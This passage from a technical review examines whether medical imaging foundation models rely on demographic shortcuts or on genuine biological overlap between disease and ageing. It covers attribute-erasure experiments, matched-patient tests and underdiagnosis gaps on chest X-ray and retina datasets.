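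ShorT tests whether a shortcut is statistically present but does not measure its size. It requires labels for the attribute, and it is unreliable if the training factor does not produce a wide range in how strongly models encode the attribute, or if some patient groups are too small to measure fairness well. Brown and colleagues also had to change the definition of a shortcut. They count an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it changes fairness without considerably improving performance, and they leave the user to decide what "considerably" means.

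### Attributes that are tied to the disease

Brown and colleagues needed this definition because the usual one, which treats any effect of the attribute as spurious, fails when the attribute is a real risk factor. Breast cancer is far more common in women and melanoma in people with light skin, so a model that ignored sex or skin tone could become less accurate. In their study of brain scans, Adeli and colleagues avoided a similar problem by applying adversarial training only to people without HIV. Yang and colleagues argue that a model's reliance on such an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect instead of being zero.

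One common test for reliance is to erase the attribute from the representation and retrain the disease classifier. If accuracy falls, it is tempting to conclude that the classifier had used the attribute as a shortcut. A small example shows why this does not follow. Suppose glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, the place where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and a feature dimension measures this change:

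$$z=y+a+\text{noise}$$

Here y is +1 for glaucoma and −1 for a healthy eye, a is +1 for an older patient and −1 for a younger one, and the noise has variance 1. In a balanced sample, age gives no information about who has glaucoma. A classifier that predicts glaucoma when z is positive is right 74% of the time. If z is the only feature dimension, it is also the age direction, so erasing age deletes it and reduces accuracy to 50%. Since age and glaucoma are unrelated in this sample, accuracy falls because the erasure removes evidence of the disease.

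Erasing age can also lower accuracy when the model relies on a shortcut. This would happen if the dimension were age plus noise and older patients in the sample had glaucoma more often. A drop in accuracy therefore does not show whether the model used a shortcut.

Unequal error rates cannot distinguish them either. In the balanced sample, the classifier based on z wrongly flags 50% of healthy older patients but only 2% of healthy younger ones. This happens because it mistakes signs of ageing for signs of disease, not because it has learned to expect glaucoma in older people. If the classifier also had the patient's age, it could use age as a suppressor, and accuracy would rise to 84%, with equal error rates at both ages. This is one way a fair model may need information about group membership, a possibility Glocker and colleagues also mention.

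Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how much erasing a patient attribute from a model's representation worsens the classification of findings that a radiologist might report. They tested 24 attributes, including 20 diagnoses from hospital records, and ten findings, using six foundation models and 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. They erased each attribute by fitting a linear regression of the representation on the attribute and subtracting the fitted values, then retrained a linear classifier for each finding.

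Probes predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing information about sex lowered the average AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001. Probes predicted race with an AUROC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the average by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, yet removing it lowered the average by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute. The strength of the association between attribute and finding, measured by the log odds ratio, explained 50.6% of the variation in these drops. Because sex was so easy to predict, a bias correlation would have ranked it among the most suspect attributes, even though a linear classifier can predict these findings almost as well without it.

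Heart failure also shows the limits of this measure. It often causes fluid in the lungs and occurs with an enlarged heart. Both are among the ten findings, so removing the direction for heart failure is bound to remove some of the evidence for them. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the loss as an association, not as proof that the model causally relies on the attribute.

### A test with matched patients

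*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, November 2026) proposed a way to separate the two explanations. A shortcut helps only if age or sex predicts the diagnosis in the data. An *overlap*, in which disease and ageing alter the image in similar ways, should remain even without that correlation. The test therefore pairs each diseased patient with a healthy patient of the same sex and within two years of the same age, so that age and sex barely predict the diagnosis. If erasing age and sex information still lowers accuracy, the loss points to an overlap.

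Sharma erases an attribute by taking the difference between the average representations of two groups, such as patients under 60 and those 60 or older, and projecting out that direction. Removing any two directions may reduce accuracy, so Sharma also assigns ages and sexes to patients at random, erases the resulting directions and subtracts the average drop in accuracy. Sharma calls what remains the *excess* and averages it over 20 different pairings. The table shows the range across three models for each disease.

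| Images and disease | AUROC lost, all patients | Excess loss, matched on age | Excess loss, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, glaucoma (ODIR-5K) | 0.008 to 0.022 | up to 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Retina, glaucoma (PAPILA) | 0.032 to 0.090 | none | too few pairs |
| Chest, cardiomegaly | up to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Chest, effusion | 0.013 to 0.022 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

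Erasure lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and disease. Matching on age alone left a small excess in four of them, which an auditor might have taken for shared biology, but the excess disappeared after matching on sex as well. Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains every loss of accuracy.

Other evidence supports this conclusion for PAPILA. The dataset's healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients, so age is an obvious shortcut. For RETFound, a retinal foundation model, comparisons between age bands accounted for 0.051 of the 0.057 loss, and comparisons within them for 0.006. Among healthy eyes, the ten with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to patients 15 years older, on average, than the ten with the lowest, but an ophthalmologist's estimates of the usual anatomical sign of glaucoma were similar in both groups. However, with only 79 matched pairs, the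 test itself could easily miss a moderate overlap.

For the other datasets, Sharma's validation gives reason for doubt. Sharma planted an overlap by shifting the representations of diseased patients along the age direction. In ODIR-5K, the larger shift increased the loss over all patients from 0.022 to 0.125 but changed the excess by only 0.008, because the retrained classifier recovered much of the erased signal from other directions. At that ratio, an overlap that caused the entire original loss would produce an excess of less than 0.002. According to Sharma, the test cannot resolve an excess smaller than 0.005, because planted age shortcuts sometimes produced false excesses of up to that size. The test therefore cannot rule out an overlap as the cause of the ODIR-5K losses. It was more sensitive on chest X-rays, where the planted overlap increased the loss by 0.052 and the excess by 0.024.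 There, an overlap could cause a loss of about 0.01 without being detected, but probably not one of 0.026.

Sharma also found that how strongly a model encoded an attribute did not predict how much its performance fell when the attribute was erased. On PAPILA, DINOv2, a general image model, encoded age less strongly than RETFound did. Linear probes explained 34% of the variation in patients' ages from DINOv2's representation and 65% from RETFound's. Yet erasing age reduced DINOv2's performance more (by 0.090, against 0.057 for RETFound). Single features often mixed age and disease. Of the 20 sparse autoencoder latents in RETFound that best predicted glaucoma, seven were also among the 20 that best predicted age, compared with at most 0.3 expected by chance. The correlation diagnostic would probably place such latents near the diagonal and could not show whether they carried a shortcut or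 an overlap.

Retraining a model's inner layers can strengthen its dependence on age without changing its accuracy. When Sharma fine-tuned part of RETFound on PAPILA, its AUROC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. An audit of the pretrained model alone would have underestimated this dependence on age.

### Erasure and underdiagnosis

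Erasing demographic information from a model's representations can change its fairness even when its accuracy barely changes. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (November 2026), Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from the representations of two foundation models on CheXpert. They then trained small neural networks to detect disease and measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which the model calls sick patients healthy. The gaps below are relative to the largest age or racial group and are averaged over three training runs.

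| Patient group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

The reductions for the two age groups were consistent, and AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. The reduction for Black patients was uncertain with BiomedCLIP and small with RAD-DINO. For patients aged 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP gap changed direction, from −0.027 to 0.035, so erasure did not bring every group closer to the reference group.

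The "exposure" in the study's title is a privacy risk: someone could work out from a model's outputs whether a patient was in its training data. Askari and Golnari compared this risk with how strongly the representation encoded each patient's sex, race and age, and found essentially no relationship in any of 72 comparisons on CheXpert. Despite the title, they did not test whether stronger encoding predicts larger underdiagnosis gaps, so their evidence about fairness comes only from erasure. It shows that the age directions contributed to the unequal errors, but not whether this happened through a shortcut or an overlap. In the optic-disc example, erasing age would also remove the gap between age groups, because the classifier could then only guess for everyone.

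Kim and colleagues seem to contradict this result. They removed age together with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which lowered the average AUROC by 0.026 but did not systematically narrow the gaps by sex or age. However, they measured those gaps as differences in AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients within each group. If a model adds the same amount to the disease score of every older patient, their ranking and AUROC stay the same, but more of them exceed a threshold that applies to all ages. Underdiagnosis rates would reveal this kind of reliance on age. Glocker and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their disease models, where the AUROC was similar across patient groups but the true and false positive rates differed.
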